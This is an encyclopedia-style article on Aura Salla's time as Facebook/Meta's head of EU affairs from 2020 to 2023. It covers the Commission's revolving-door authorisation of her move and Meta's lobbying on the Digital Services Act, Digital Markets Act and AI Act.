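# Aura Salla as Meta's head of EU affairs, 2020–2023

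## From the Commission to Facebook: the appointment of May 2020

Aura Salla, a Finnish politician from the centre-right National Coalition Party, ran the Brussels policy office of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) from May 2020 to April 2023. She joined from the European Commission, the EU's executive, where she had worked since 2014, and left for a seat in the Finnish parliament. She has sat in the European Parliament since July 2024.

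The job mattered because of its timing. *Private and public office* (Armangau and Vasques, 2024), a Euronews article on moves between government and industry, describes Salla as the face of Facebook in Brussels while the EU negotiated its two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission proposed a third law, the AI Act, eleven months after she started. Salla had also come from the Commission, which was drafting these laws. Critics objected to that in 2020, and Transparency International EU raised the objection again in 2026 in its *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

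### Three laws and how the EU made them

The DSA governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to society. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal posts and must explain why they remove posts. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Instagram, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate.

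The DMA sets conduct rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. Under competition law, regulators had to prove an abuse afterwards, case by case. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates as controlling an important route between businesses and users. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine a person's data across its services without consent. This rule matters to Meta because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

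The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for others, such as software that sorts job applicants, and leaves most unregulated. It also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses, including ones their makers did not plan. The Commission's original proposal had no such rules.

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind, and it normally consults the public first. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments. A parliamentary committee appoints one member, the rapporteur, to draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiators, while national officials work out the Council's position. The three institutions settle the final text in closed talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on it. Lobbyists can approach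 Commission officials while they draft the proposal, members of Parliament while they amend it, and national governments throughout.

Outsiders see little of the later stages. The Council refused public access to documents from the DSA and DMA negotiations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, opened a case in April 2022. The Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the Council of the European Union’s refusal* (2023) came more than nine months after negotiators agreed on both laws.

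| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Salla leaves the Commission |
| 18 May 2020 | Salla starts at Facebook |
| June to September 2020 | The Commission consults the public on the planned platform rules |
| 15 December 2020 | The Commission proposes the DSA and the DMA |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 24 March 2022 | Negotiators agree the DMA |
| 23 April 2022 | Negotiators agree the DSA |
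| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position on the AI Act |
| April 2023 | Salla leaves Meta for the Finnish parliament |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree the AI Act |

Salla was in post for the DSA and DMA from the public consultation to the final deal. She left about halfway through the AI Act's legislative process, before trilogues began. Meta kept lobbying on the Act after she left. *Facebook ireland limited*, an entry on LobbyFacts, lists a meeting on the AI Act on 1 December 2023 with a member of the cabinet, or private office, of Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. Campaign groups use the LobbyFacts site to archive lobbying declarations and published Commission meetings. Negotiators reached a deal on the Act about a week after the meeting.

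### Salla's career and the new job

Salla, born in 1984, has a master's degree in political science from the University of Turku. Her speaker profile at the European Internet Forum lists early jobs as a speechwriter and political adviser in the Finnish parliament, then as a project manager at the consultancy Recommended Finland, where she specialised in public affairs and EU communications. She ran unsuccessfully for the European Parliament in 2014 and 2019. From 2018 to 2020 she chaired the party council of the National Coalition Party, which belongs to the European People's Party, the main centre-right alliance in EU politics. Digital Watch's *Facebook’s new head of EU Affairs comes from the EPSC* highlighted that connection and her Commission work when it reported the appointment.

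Salla started at the Commission in 2014, in the cabinet of Jyrki Katainen, the Finnish vice-president responsible for jobs, growth, investment and competitiveness. She then became a foreign policy and communications adviser at the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the in-house think tank of Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Her last Commission post was at IDEA ("Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action"), the advisory service of Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen.

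Much of what the public knows about her departure comes from *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants*, an October 2020 article by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The article lists her final portfolio as cybersecurity, hybrid threats (hostile acts by a state that stop short of open war), disinformation, election interference, EU defence and Russia. It also says she worked at IDEA for over a year, which is very unlikely because von der Leyen took office in December 2019 and Salla left in February 2020. The year presumably includes her time at the EPSC, where Digital Watch places the same work.

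None of this was platform regulation as such; the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, led the work on the DSA. But disinformation and election interference had caused Facebook the most trouble with European politicians since 2018, when it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

Her new title was Public Policy Director, Head of EU Affairs. According to Digital Watch, she led the Brussels team's work with the EU institutions for Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and the virtual-reality business Oculus. *Aura Salla*, a speaker profile from the economics think tank Bruegel, also lists relations with member states. The team had recruited from public office before. Salla's two predecessors were a former member of the European Parliament and a former Danish official. *The revolving door*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and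 LobbyControl, found that about seven in ten of the team's accredited lobbyists in 2022 had a background in public office.

### The Commission's authorisation

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, the law on the employment of EU officials, requires anyone who leaves the Commission to ask its permission for any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to the person's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission manages ‘revolving door’ moves*, of May 2022, the former official gives 30 working days' notice, during which the human resources department consults the person's old department and the Commission's lawyers.

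Salla gave notice on 31 March 2020, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and announced the job publicly on 6 May. The Commission authorised it on 13 May, 43 days after the notice and within 30 working days, excluding the Easter holidays. *Movers and Shakers* (Bartoloni, 2020), a column on Brussels appointments, had already given 18 May as her first day. AALEP's *REVIEW OF NEW APPOINTMENTS (FIRST SIX MONTHS 2020)* (2020), which reposts items from Politico's newsletter, confirms that she started then.

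The announcement came on 6 May 2020, a week before the authorisation on 13 May, and Salla started work five days after that. Corporate Europe Observatory's own article mistakenly gives the gap between the announcement and the authorisation as "two weeks". Its 2022 piece with LobbyControl says Salla started work while the authorisation was still pending and that approval followed a month later, but the dated sources from 2020 rule this out.

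The milder criticism, that Salla and Facebook announced the appointment before the Commission had ruled on it, is valid. Before it ruled, senior Commission officials congratulated her on the announcement, including some from DG CNECT, the department that would be regulating her new employer. After Salla had started the job, Digital Watch wrote that the Commission was "set to investigate" the appointment under the staff rules, but the assessment under those rules had already ended with the authorisation of 13 May.

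The decision, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, barred Salla for six months from professional contact with IDEA on behalf of Facebook or its companies, including taking part in IDEA's events. For a year she was to have no professional contacts "aiming at lobbying or advocacy" with the Commission on matters related to her last three years of work. She was also not to exploit confidential insights into policy, strategy or internal processes acquired in the service. The quoted terms left her free to lobby the Parliament and national governments, and to lobby the Commission on other subjects.

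Salla's own account at the time, as Politico reported it, was slightly narrower than "related to" her work. She said she could not lobby on projects for which she had been personally responsible at the EPSC or IDEA. The difference may come from the newsletter's paraphrase.

The quoted wording gives the length of Salla's limit but not its start date. The year ended in February 2021 if it ran from her departure from the Commission, or in May 2021 if it ran from the decision. A separate statutory ban on lobbying by former senior managers runs for 12 months from when they leave the service, according to the European Commission (2022), but Salla was an adviser, and it is unclear whether that ban applied to her.

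On either reading, the one-year limit overlapped with the drafting of the DSA, including the consultation and the proposal of 15 December 2020. It expired while Parliament and Council were still working out their separate positions, well before the trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act either after the limit had expired or about three weeks before it did. The starting date makes more difference to the six-month ban on contact with IDEA. If that ban ran from her departure, about half of it had already passed by 18 May.

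It is harder to say how much of the DSA the limit covered, because the limit restricted lobbying by subject and the quoted terms mention no bill. The DSA's provisions on disinformation and elections are closely related to Salla's old portfolio, but its rules for online marketplaces and most of the DMA are not. On a plain reading of the terms, she could have discussed large parts of both laws with the Commission from her first week.

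### The dispute over the conditions

Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the limits on Salla's own contacts with former colleagues did not stop her advising Facebook's other lobbyists on whom to approach, how and when. It called the confidentiality condition "particularly ridiculous", since nobody could tell whether she was using inside knowledge, and complained that the Commission had no way to check compliance with any of the terms. The group's press release, *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020), concluded that the Commission should have refused outright to approve the job. It cited the precedent of Adam Farkas, the head of the EU's banking agency, who left to run a financial lobby group; the Ombudsman had found that the agency should have forbidden the move. The parallel is imperfect, since Farkas ran an agency and Salla was an adviser.

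Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, took up the case the next day. In *That's why an EU ethics body*, Freund (2020) argued that most Commission staff do not know which former colleagues are under a contact ban, and that compliance therefore depends on companies with an interest in breaking the ban.

Facebook told Corporate Europe Observatory that Salla was doing her job "in strict compliance with the decision the European Commission took", and did not comment on the alleged conflict of interest. This did not answer the group's and Freund's complaint that she could meet every condition and still be of great use to Facebook's lobbying. Neither had accused her of breaking a condition. In 2024 Salla defended such moves in general terms, telling Euronews that working in both sectors is "completely normal and should be encouraged" and that officials who know the private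 sector can make better law.

Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained figures on the Commission's decisions. In 2019 the Commission approved 363 requests from people who had left and refused 3. It approved another 594 from staff who wanted outside work during unpaid leave, and refused 3. The overall refusal rate was 0.62%, and the rate for people who had left, as Salla had, was 0.8%. These rates don't show how many requests should have been refused, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself grants that many of the moves were probably harmless. According to the meeting report by the European Ombudsman (2021), the Commission told the Ombudsman's staff in December 2021 that the vast majority of requests came from contract and temporary staff or raised no conflict of interest, and that informal advice led some people to drop a problematic request before the Commission had to refuse it.

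At the same meeting, the Commission defended its general approach. It said that it forbids a job only when neither a bar on particular subjects nor a period without contact can contain the risk, and that it had done so ten times between 2019 and 2021. It trusts former staff to tell their new employers about the conditions and does not ask for proof. It circulates each decision to the departments concerned, follows the press, and can open disciplinary proceedings over a breach. It said that someone barred from working on a matter is also in breach if they advise colleagues about it behind the scenes. The report does not name Salla, though the decisions inspected included some on staff from the EPSC and IDEA.

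That last answer would be good if the Commission had barred Salla from working on disinformation or elections. But the terms that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes barred certain contacts and the use of confidential information, so the objection about advice seems right in her case. The two sides barely disagree about the facts on monitoring. The Commission relied on trust and on outsiders to notice breaches, and considered that proportionate to the risk.

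In May 2022, the Ombudsman issued a decision that made no findings on individual cases. She asked the Commission to authorise such moves by former senior staff only under restrictions that it can credibly monitor and enforce, and otherwise to forbid the job temporarily. She wrote that the Commission should at least demand evidence that the new employer has seen the restrictions.

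## The Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, 2020–2022

Facebook criticized the DMA's method far more than its aims. The main document is its *Preliminary Comments on the EU Digital Markets Act* (2021), a four-page paper filed with the Irish government about a month after the Commission's proposal. Later in 2021 the company sent longer comments to BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, which had drafted a report on regulating gatekeepers. Both papers are unsigned, so they are evidence of the company's position, not of anything Salla said.

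### What Facebook asked for on the DMA

The Commission proposed to presume that any company above certain turnover and user thresholds was a gatekeeper. Facebook accepted that it was "unlikely to be a fringe case", but wanted designation to be "transparent, rebuttable and consistent with legal norms". It also asked what evidence the Commission would need to designate a company below the thresholds, and what would have to change for a gatekeeper to lose the status.

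In its comments to BEREC, Facebook asked for the law to make clear that a company could contest the designation of a single service. It argued that a service can have many users and still be a challenger to more established rivals. This was probably the more useful request, since Facebook had no real prospect of escaping designation as a company. Meta later got one service, Facebook Marketplace, off the list when the Commission withdrew its designation on 23 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2026). The Commission did so because Marketplace had too few business users, not because of the competitive position that Facebook had wanted it to weigh.

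Facebook objected mainly to Article 5, a list of obligations that bind a gatekeeper without a prior decision applying them to that company. Facebook argued that gatekeepers make money in very different ways, so a single list works only if the Commission has "got it right" for all of them and can foresee how the market will develop. It preferred Article 6, under which the Commission could specify what an obligation meant for a particular company after talking to it.

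This argument has some merit, because a rule written for app stores can fit a social network badly. But the DMA was meant to replace case-by-case treatment. The Commission's competition case against Google's shopping service took more than six years from opening to decision, and every round of dialogue gives a gatekeeper another chance to delay.

In its BEREC comments, Facebook turned its preference for dialogue into a proposed procedure, which it called a protected "first attempt". A company would file its plan for complying with each Article 5 duty. If the regulator raised no objection by a deadline, the company would be presumed to comply. If the regulator objected, the company could change the plan. The regulator could still open proceedings later against a plan it had not objected to, but could not impose a fine.

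Facebook also wanted an efficiency defence, meaning a chance to show that a banned practice does more good than harm. Competition law allows arguments of this kind. Facebook conceded that the defence might not make sense for every provision, because it would add to the regulator's work.

The table compares these requests with the final law, Regulation 2022/1925. Legislators inserted a new Article 7 on messaging, so the old Articles 7, 8 and 9 became Articles 8, 9 and 10.

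| Facebook's request | Commission proposal (2020) | Final DMA (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| A right to rebut designation | Allowed by Article 3(4) | Allowed by Article 3(5), but only "exceptionally" |
| Clearer criteria for losing gatekeeper status | Article 4: a substantial change in the facts | Article 4: much the same test, with a review at least every three years |
| Few or no self-executing obligations | Article 5 list | Article 5 list remains |
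| Obligations specified in dialogue | Articles 6 and 7: a company could ask, with no right to an answer | Articles 6 and 8: a company can ask, and the Commission has discretion |
| A power for the Commission to issue guidance | None | Article 47 |
| An efficiency defence | None | None |
| Exemptions to protect users or the service | Article 9: public morality, health and security only | Article 10: public health and security only |

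Facebook lost on the points it cared about most. Where the final text matches a request, that is weak evidence that lobbying produced it. The right to rebut designation was in the proposal before Facebook wrote its paper, and the final version is stricter. BEREC, a body of public regulators, had also called for a continuing dialogue with gatekeepers and other interested parties.

In a smaller complaint, Facebook told BEREC that companies would have to answer the Commission's preliminary findings within 14 days, and asked for at least four weeks. This misread the proposal, under which 14 days was the shortest deadline the Commission could set. The final law kept that minimum.

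### Messaging services and Apple

Facebook owned two of the largest messaging services in Europe, WhatsApp and Messenger. It told BEREC that the EU's telecoms code already covered such services, but only since December 2020, and that most member states were late in applying it. Facebook argued that regulators should see how the code worked before adding obligations that might overlap with it.

The legislators did the opposite and added Article 7, which requires a gatekeeper to let a rival messaging service connect to its own if the rival asks. Text messages and files between two people come first, group chats within two years of designation, and calls within four. The gatekeeper must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption. Sitra, a Finnish public fund that works on the future of society, lists WhatsApp and Messenger among the services the Commission designated.

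The company saw one attraction in the DMA, and on the day of the proposal an unnamed Facebook spokesman told reporters, "We hope the DMA will also set boundaries for Apple." Gadgets 360 reported that the two companies were fighting over a new iPhone feature that let users stop advertisers from tracking them across apps. The spokesman accused Apple of using its control over devices and the app store to harm developers, consumers and "large platforms like Facebook".

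This fits poorly with the paper of a month later, in which Facebook warned against fixed prohibitions on large companies. The DMA did set boundaries for Apple, which must now accept rival app stores and let developers direct customers to offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking the rule on outside offers. But the DMA does not ban the tracking feature that started the quarrel.

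### One rule in full: combining personal data

Article 5(a) of the proposal barred a gatekeeper from combining a user's data from different services unless it had offered the user a specific choice and the user had consented, as defined in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For example, showing someone advertisements for pans on Facebook because they watched cooking videos on Instagram requires combining data from the two services. The rule also covered data from other companies' services.

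In the BEREC comments, Facebook asked for an exception for safety, integrity and security. It gave a strong example: a company that finds an account sharing child sexual abuse material on one service should be able to remove that person's accounts from all its services.

The final rule, Article 5(2), separately bans combining data, using data from one service in another, signing users in to other services in order to combine data, and using data from third parties' services for advertising. A gatekeeper may do any of these things with the user's consent, but if the user refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. The rule has no general safety exception, but a gatekeeper can process data without consent to meet a legal obligation, protect someone's life or perform a public task, which would cover part of what Facebook wanted. It cannot rely on its own legitimate interests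 or its contract with the user to justify processing without consent.

The preamble to the final law also explains that, for users to have a real choice, those who refuse should get a "less personalised but equivalent alternative". Its quality may be lower only as a direct result of the gatekeeper having less data. This became the central issue in the case against Meta.

In November 2023, with the obligations due to apply from March 2024, Meta asked European users either to consent to the combination of their data for personalised advertising or to pay a monthly subscription for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking Article 5(2). It decided that users could not consent freely because they had no equivalent option that used less of their data. The fine covered the period up to November 2024, when Meta added a free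 version with advertisements that were less personalised.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, responded by accusing the Commission of trying to "handicap successful American businesses" while holding Chinese and European companies to different standards. He compared the forced change of business model to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff". The point about China is weak, since Sitra's list of gatekeepers includes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Anna Cavazzini, who chairs the Parliament's internal market committee, said that to avoid fines, companies "just have to comply with European law" (European Interest, *Chair Anna Cavazzini reacts to first Commission decision*).

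Three months later, Meta made a more detailed argument in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025). It said that the free version introduced in November 2024 used almost 90% less data, and that users closed advertisements as "irrelevant" or "repetitive" almost 800% more often. It also said that small businesses suffered most because they depend on advertisements that prompt an immediate response.

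These are Meta's own early figures, but advertisements plausibly work less well with less data. The legislators had accepted this when they allowed for a loss of quality caused by the missing data. The figures do not show that users would have agreed to share their data if Meta had offered them a free alternative from the start.

The outcome might have been different under Facebook's 2021 proposal to protect a company's first attempt at compliance. Meta would have filed its two-option model in advance, and the Commission could have fined Meta only after objecting in time and giving it a chance to change the model.

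The dispute continued after the fine. In a notice of 8 December 2025, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, the European Commission acknowledged Meta's undertaking to let users choose between full personalisation and an option that uses less data. The Commission described this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks, so it evidently did not count the version of November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under DMA* (2025) gave January 2026 as the date for the new options.

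Critics wanted more, and in Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) campaigners warned of a "consent-consent-or-pay" model and argued that the option without personalised advertisements should use no personal data. In its compliance report of the same month, Meta (2026) maintained that it had been fully compliant since 6 March 2024. This contradicts the Commission's decision, which found a breach during that period.

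### The DSA and the fight over advertising

Facebook's position on the DSA is harder to document, though its public tone was much warmer. The spokesman who complained about Apple in December 2020 also said that the new rules were "on the right track to help preserve what is good about the internet". He added that the company had "long called for regulation on harmful content" and had contributed to the EU's voluntary code on hate speech. His published remarks did not cover personalised advertising or researchers' access to data.

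*New Features and Additional Transparency Measures*, written in August 2023 by Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, helps to explain the warmth. Clegg wrote that the DSA was right to hold large platforms to account through reporting and auditing rather than trying to "micromanage individual pieces of content". He also asked that the DSA keep its primacy over national laws. Salla had left by then, and Meta had good reason to praise a law it now had to obey, so the text is only a rough guide to what Facebook wanted in 2020.

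The Commission's proposal posed little threat to Meta's advertising income. It required platforms to label advertisements and explain why a user was seeing them, but did not restrict the use of personal data to target them. Members of the European Parliament wanted to go further. By late October 2021, positions on a ban on personalised advertising were converging in the internal market committee, according to Table.Media's *Personalized advertising dominates DSA debate at IMCO* (2021), although the talks as a whole were slow.

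Frances Haugen appeared before the Parliament on 8 November 2021. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had leaked internal documents and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. She told MEPs that the company knew many ways to slow the spread of extremist and false posts. "But they choose not to, because they will grow less", she said (Walt, 2021, *‘Create a game changer for the world’*). She also argued that collecting personal data feeds hate speech, because platforms use the data to amplify it among the people most likely to respond.

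The European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs* records that Haugen praised the bill for avoiding rules about particular kinds of content, asked for transparent risk assessments, and warned against exemptions for media organisations and trade secrets. Euronews (2021) quoted her as saying that Facebook could no longer be "the judge, the jury, the prosecutor and the witness".

Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, told Walt that companies like Facebook were steering lawmakers' attention towards hate speech and away from limits on personal data, which would hurt their advertising business model. This is an opponent's interpretation of the company's strategy, but it fits the spokesman's 2020 remarks, which dealt only with harmful content.

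Some people outside the industry did not want a tougher law. Julia Reda, a former MEP, warned that the DSA could end internet services' limited liability for what their users post, and so threaten free communication.

The company's best-known replies to Haugen, which do not address the DSA, came a month before the Brussels hearing, after her testimony to the US Senate. Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, said, "We don't agree with her characterization of the many issues she testified about." Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that many of the claims made no sense. In a post quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies Before Parliament*, he called the idea that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit "deeply illogical".

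On 20 January 2022 the Parliament adopted its position. It voted for amendments on "tracking-free advertising", a ban on using minors' data for targeted advertisements and a right to compensation, according to Wikipedia's *Digital Services Act*. Geese had said in November that Haugen strengthened the case for a tough law. Positions on advertising were already converging before the hearing, so it is hard to say how much Haugen influenced the vote.

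The final law contains two limits on personalised advertising:

- Article 26 bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.
- Article 28 bans advertisements based on profiling with a user's personal data when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

Meta can still profile adults from what they watch, follow and click, as long as it avoids the sensitive categories and has a legal basis under the GDPR. The DSA therefore left most of Meta's advertising business unchanged. The DMA's rule on combining data has hurt that business more.

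Meta changed its advertising to teenagers in February 2023, while Salla was still in post and six months before the DSA applied to the company. According to Clegg, advertisers worldwide could now use only age and location to reach users aged 13 to 17. He presented the change as part of keeping the apps suitable for teenagers.

Clegg also announced a library of public posts for researchers and said that Meta had made its tools for reporting illegal content easier to use. But in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too difficult for researchers to access data and for users to report illegal content. On 30 November 2026, Meta settled the case on reporting and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*).

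### Salla's own words

Statements by Salla herself about Article 5, the advertising vote or Haugen are hard to find, though she did receive press attention. Politico ranked her eighth among the "rulemakers" in its 2021 list of people in European technology and called her "Zuckerberg's woman in Brussels". In March 2021 the Finnish newspaper *Maaseudun Tulevaisuus* quoted her in a headline, "Olen unelmahommissa" ("I'm in my dream job").

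Salla's clearest contribution to the policy debate came on 2 September 2021, at a Bruegel panel on industrial policy. The published record is a summary, not a transcript. Schraepen (2021) reported in *Brave new digital industrial policy* that she called for smart regulation, transparency, accountability and sanctions. She blamed Europe's lack of large technology companies on its fragmented internal market and warned against fragmenting regulation as well. She wanted privacy protection, but said companies need data to innovate and that rules on transferring data outside the EU were instrumental to this.

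Most of this agrees with the company's papers. Facebook had also asked for consistent rules across the EU and objected to the room the DMA left for national competition law. But Salla also favoured different obligations for companies of different sizes, on the grounds that bigger firms carry a bigger responsibility. That is closer to the logic of the DMA than to Facebook's argument to BEREC that a large service may still be a challenger. Her remark was a general one, made on a panel and compatible with many positions on the details, so it does not show a break with her employer.

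Salla has spoken more frankly since leaving Meta. In a July 2026 interview, given as an MEP, she recalled that when she prepared Zuckerberg for meetings with European commissioners, he used to ask her, "Why do you do this to yourselves?" She said that Meta's leaders took an interest in politics mainly when it slowed their business (Rämö, 2026, *Suojelemme samppanjaa ja juustoja, mutta emme ymmärrä datan arvoa, sanoo Aura Salla*). She described some American colleagues' understanding of society, or of Europe, as "very limited".

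She also argued in the interview that EU digital rules hurt European companies most, because Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta have "huge armies of lawyers" to fight over how to interpret them. Her example of European caution was the GDPR, which applies to small firms as well as large ones. The argument is much weaker against the DMA, because its obligations apply only to gatekeepers.

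## The AI Act while Salla was at Meta, April 2021 to April 2023

The evidence of what Meta wanted from the AI Act is thinner than for the DMA. While Salla was at the company, the Commission proposed the Act, a consultation followed, and the Council agreed its position. Parliament appointed two rapporteurs in December 2021, and its members had filed thousands of amendments by June 2022, but it had not settled its position when she left.

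### How the proposal would have touched Meta

Meta mostly used AI to rank posts, choose advertisements and detect harmful content. The Commission put none of these uses on its high-risk list, which covered areas such as education, policing and migration. Other parts of the proposal were more relevant to Meta's business.

One ban covered systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Another covered systems that do the same by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. The Commission's wording applied only to systems meant to distort behaviour. If a critic argued that a feed that keeps showing a teenager posts about self-harm falls under the second ban, Meta could reply that it ranks posts only to show people what interests them. The Council later extended both bans to systems that have this effect, whatever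 their aim, which made the Act stricter for Meta on this point.

The high-risk list included AI used in recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies". This could have covered the software that decides which Facebook users see a job advertisement. The final Act is more explicit and mentions targeted job advertisements. Parliament did not seek to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks to the list until June 2023, and negotiators dropped the idea.

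The biometric rules mattered less to Meta. The ban on identifying people remotely in real time applied only to law enforcement in public spaces. Remote identification was on the high-risk list, and Facebook might have had to argue that its system for recognising faces in users' photos was not "remote". In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates.

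The proposal also contained disclosure duties for systems that interact with people, recognise emotions, sort people by biometric traits, or generate or manipulate images, sound or video (Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, 2021). Meta would have had to make sure people knew when they were talking to one of its chatbots. The duty to disclose a deepfake fell on whoever used the system to make it, not on the platform that hosted it.

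### What Facebook asked for

The Commission took feedback on the proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 responses, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Irish consultation closed two weeks earlier. Web searches show no response from Facebook to either consultation, though the Commission's feedback portal may contain one.

The company's clearest statement is a year older and concerns the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission set out its options. Facebook's *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020), a post signed by Nick Clegg four weeks after Salla started the job, summarises the comments the company had filed the day before.

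Clegg agreed that the EU should regulate only the riskiest uses of AI, and hoped that its rules would become a global standard. He asked for precise definitions of AI and of high-risk uses, without open-ended terms such as "immaterial damage". He objected to having regulators or outside auditors check a system before it goes into use, which he thought would overburden developers. He preferred the GDPR's method, under which a company assesses its own risks and the regulator steps in if it does this badly.

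The Commission had largely accepted self-assessment by the time it published the proposal. The makers of most systems on the high-risk list could certify their own compliance. Outside bodies would check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all told the Commission in private that their corporate principles equipped them for "robust self-assessment". EU product law already let manufacturers certify many ordinary goods themselves, so the Commission also had a model for self-assessment that didn't come from these companies.

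### Open Loop

Clegg's post also offered to test draft rules with European officials. Meta later did so through Open Loop, a programme it supports that has companies try out proposed rules before they become law. According to Open Loop, 62 participants from more than 50 AI companies commented on selected articles of the Act in June and July 2022. The programme's partners were two Estonian ministries and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority.

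Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* divides the work into three parts. One examined whether companies could meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Another dealt with regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. The last looked for an alternative to the Act's division of companies into "providers", which develop a system, and "users", which deploy it.

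The first results came out in November 2022, written by Gomes de Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law firm Burges Salmon drew these points from them:

- Companies can find it hard to tell which role they have under the Act, and their liability depends on it.
- Without more guidance, the rules on risk management, data and technical documentation may be impractical and burdensome.
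- What a company should disclose about a system depends on who needs the information and when.

In *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (March 2023), Andrade and Zarra presented six recommendations for making the Act clearer and more workable. They still said it could be a "key piece of legislation" for trustworthy AI. Both worked on AI policy at Meta, and Salla was not an author of either text.

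The complaints about clarity are believable, since a small firm without a legal department gains a lot from knowing which duties apply to it. However, the participants were companies commenting on rules they would have to pay to follow. The exercise could show where the text confused them, but not whether the requirements would protect anyone, which a legislator also has to weigh.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Council text

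The Commission's proposal regulated a language model when it was used to screen job applicants, but not when it was used to write advertising copy. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". A firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would therefore have to meet all the requirements itself.

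General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council draft of November 2021, under which putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed that developers of general-purpose systems should have duties of their own. These were lighter than the duties for high-risk systems, and developers would check their own compliance. The Commission now supported including the concept. The minutes show that national governments disagreed, and some wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law altogether.

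Google told the Commission in July 2022 that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next in line to chair the Council, that nobody can comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool is for. In September the US government made much the same objection in a paper it sent to the Czechs.

The objection is reasonable, because it is hard to manage the risks of an unknown use. But only the developer knows what data a model was trained on and how it performed in testing, and a small firm that builds on the model can't repair its faults. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, advised its members against signing an industry letter on the subject because he saw no benefit in it for small firms.

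The Council's position of December 2022 postponed the question, since the high-risk rules would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would first assess the likely effects and then decide how to adapt the rules in an implementing act, a follow-up measure that fills in the details of a law. Schyns put the delay at a year and a half or more. A developer could also avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses.

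Schyns treats this as a victory for the technology companies. They gained time, but Google and Microsoft had wanted developers to have no such duties, and the Council accepted in principle that they should have them. Some governments had opposed regulation for reasons of their own, and the Council's secrecy makes it hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position, and the debate soon moved beyond that position. In February 2023 Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the trilogues would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI, but the final Act has a separate chapter of binding rules for such models.

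Meta's part in this is unclear. Schyns quotes Google and Microsoft at length on general-purpose AI but quotes no demand by Meta. On 11 October 2021, Facebook told Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet that it was in touch with national governments and MEPs about the Act. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 10 meetings with Meta on AI, against 28 with Google and 14 with Microsoft. These are minimum figures, because most MEPs did not have to record their meetings.

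Meta also sponsored Allied for Startups, which signed the letter that Toffaletti advised against. BSA, a software industry group, organised the letter, which urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Allied for Startups says its sponsors have no voting rights and that it forms its positions with its member associations, so its signature is poor evidence of Meta's view. Meta probably had less at stake than Google and Microsoft at the time, because they were building these models into products for business customers, while Meta mostly published its own for researchers.

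### The trade associations and the Council text

Trade associations left a fuller record. According to LobbyFacts, Meta listed DOT Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and BusinessEurope among its memberships for 2023. But each represents many companies, and none of their papers shows what Meta itself asked for.

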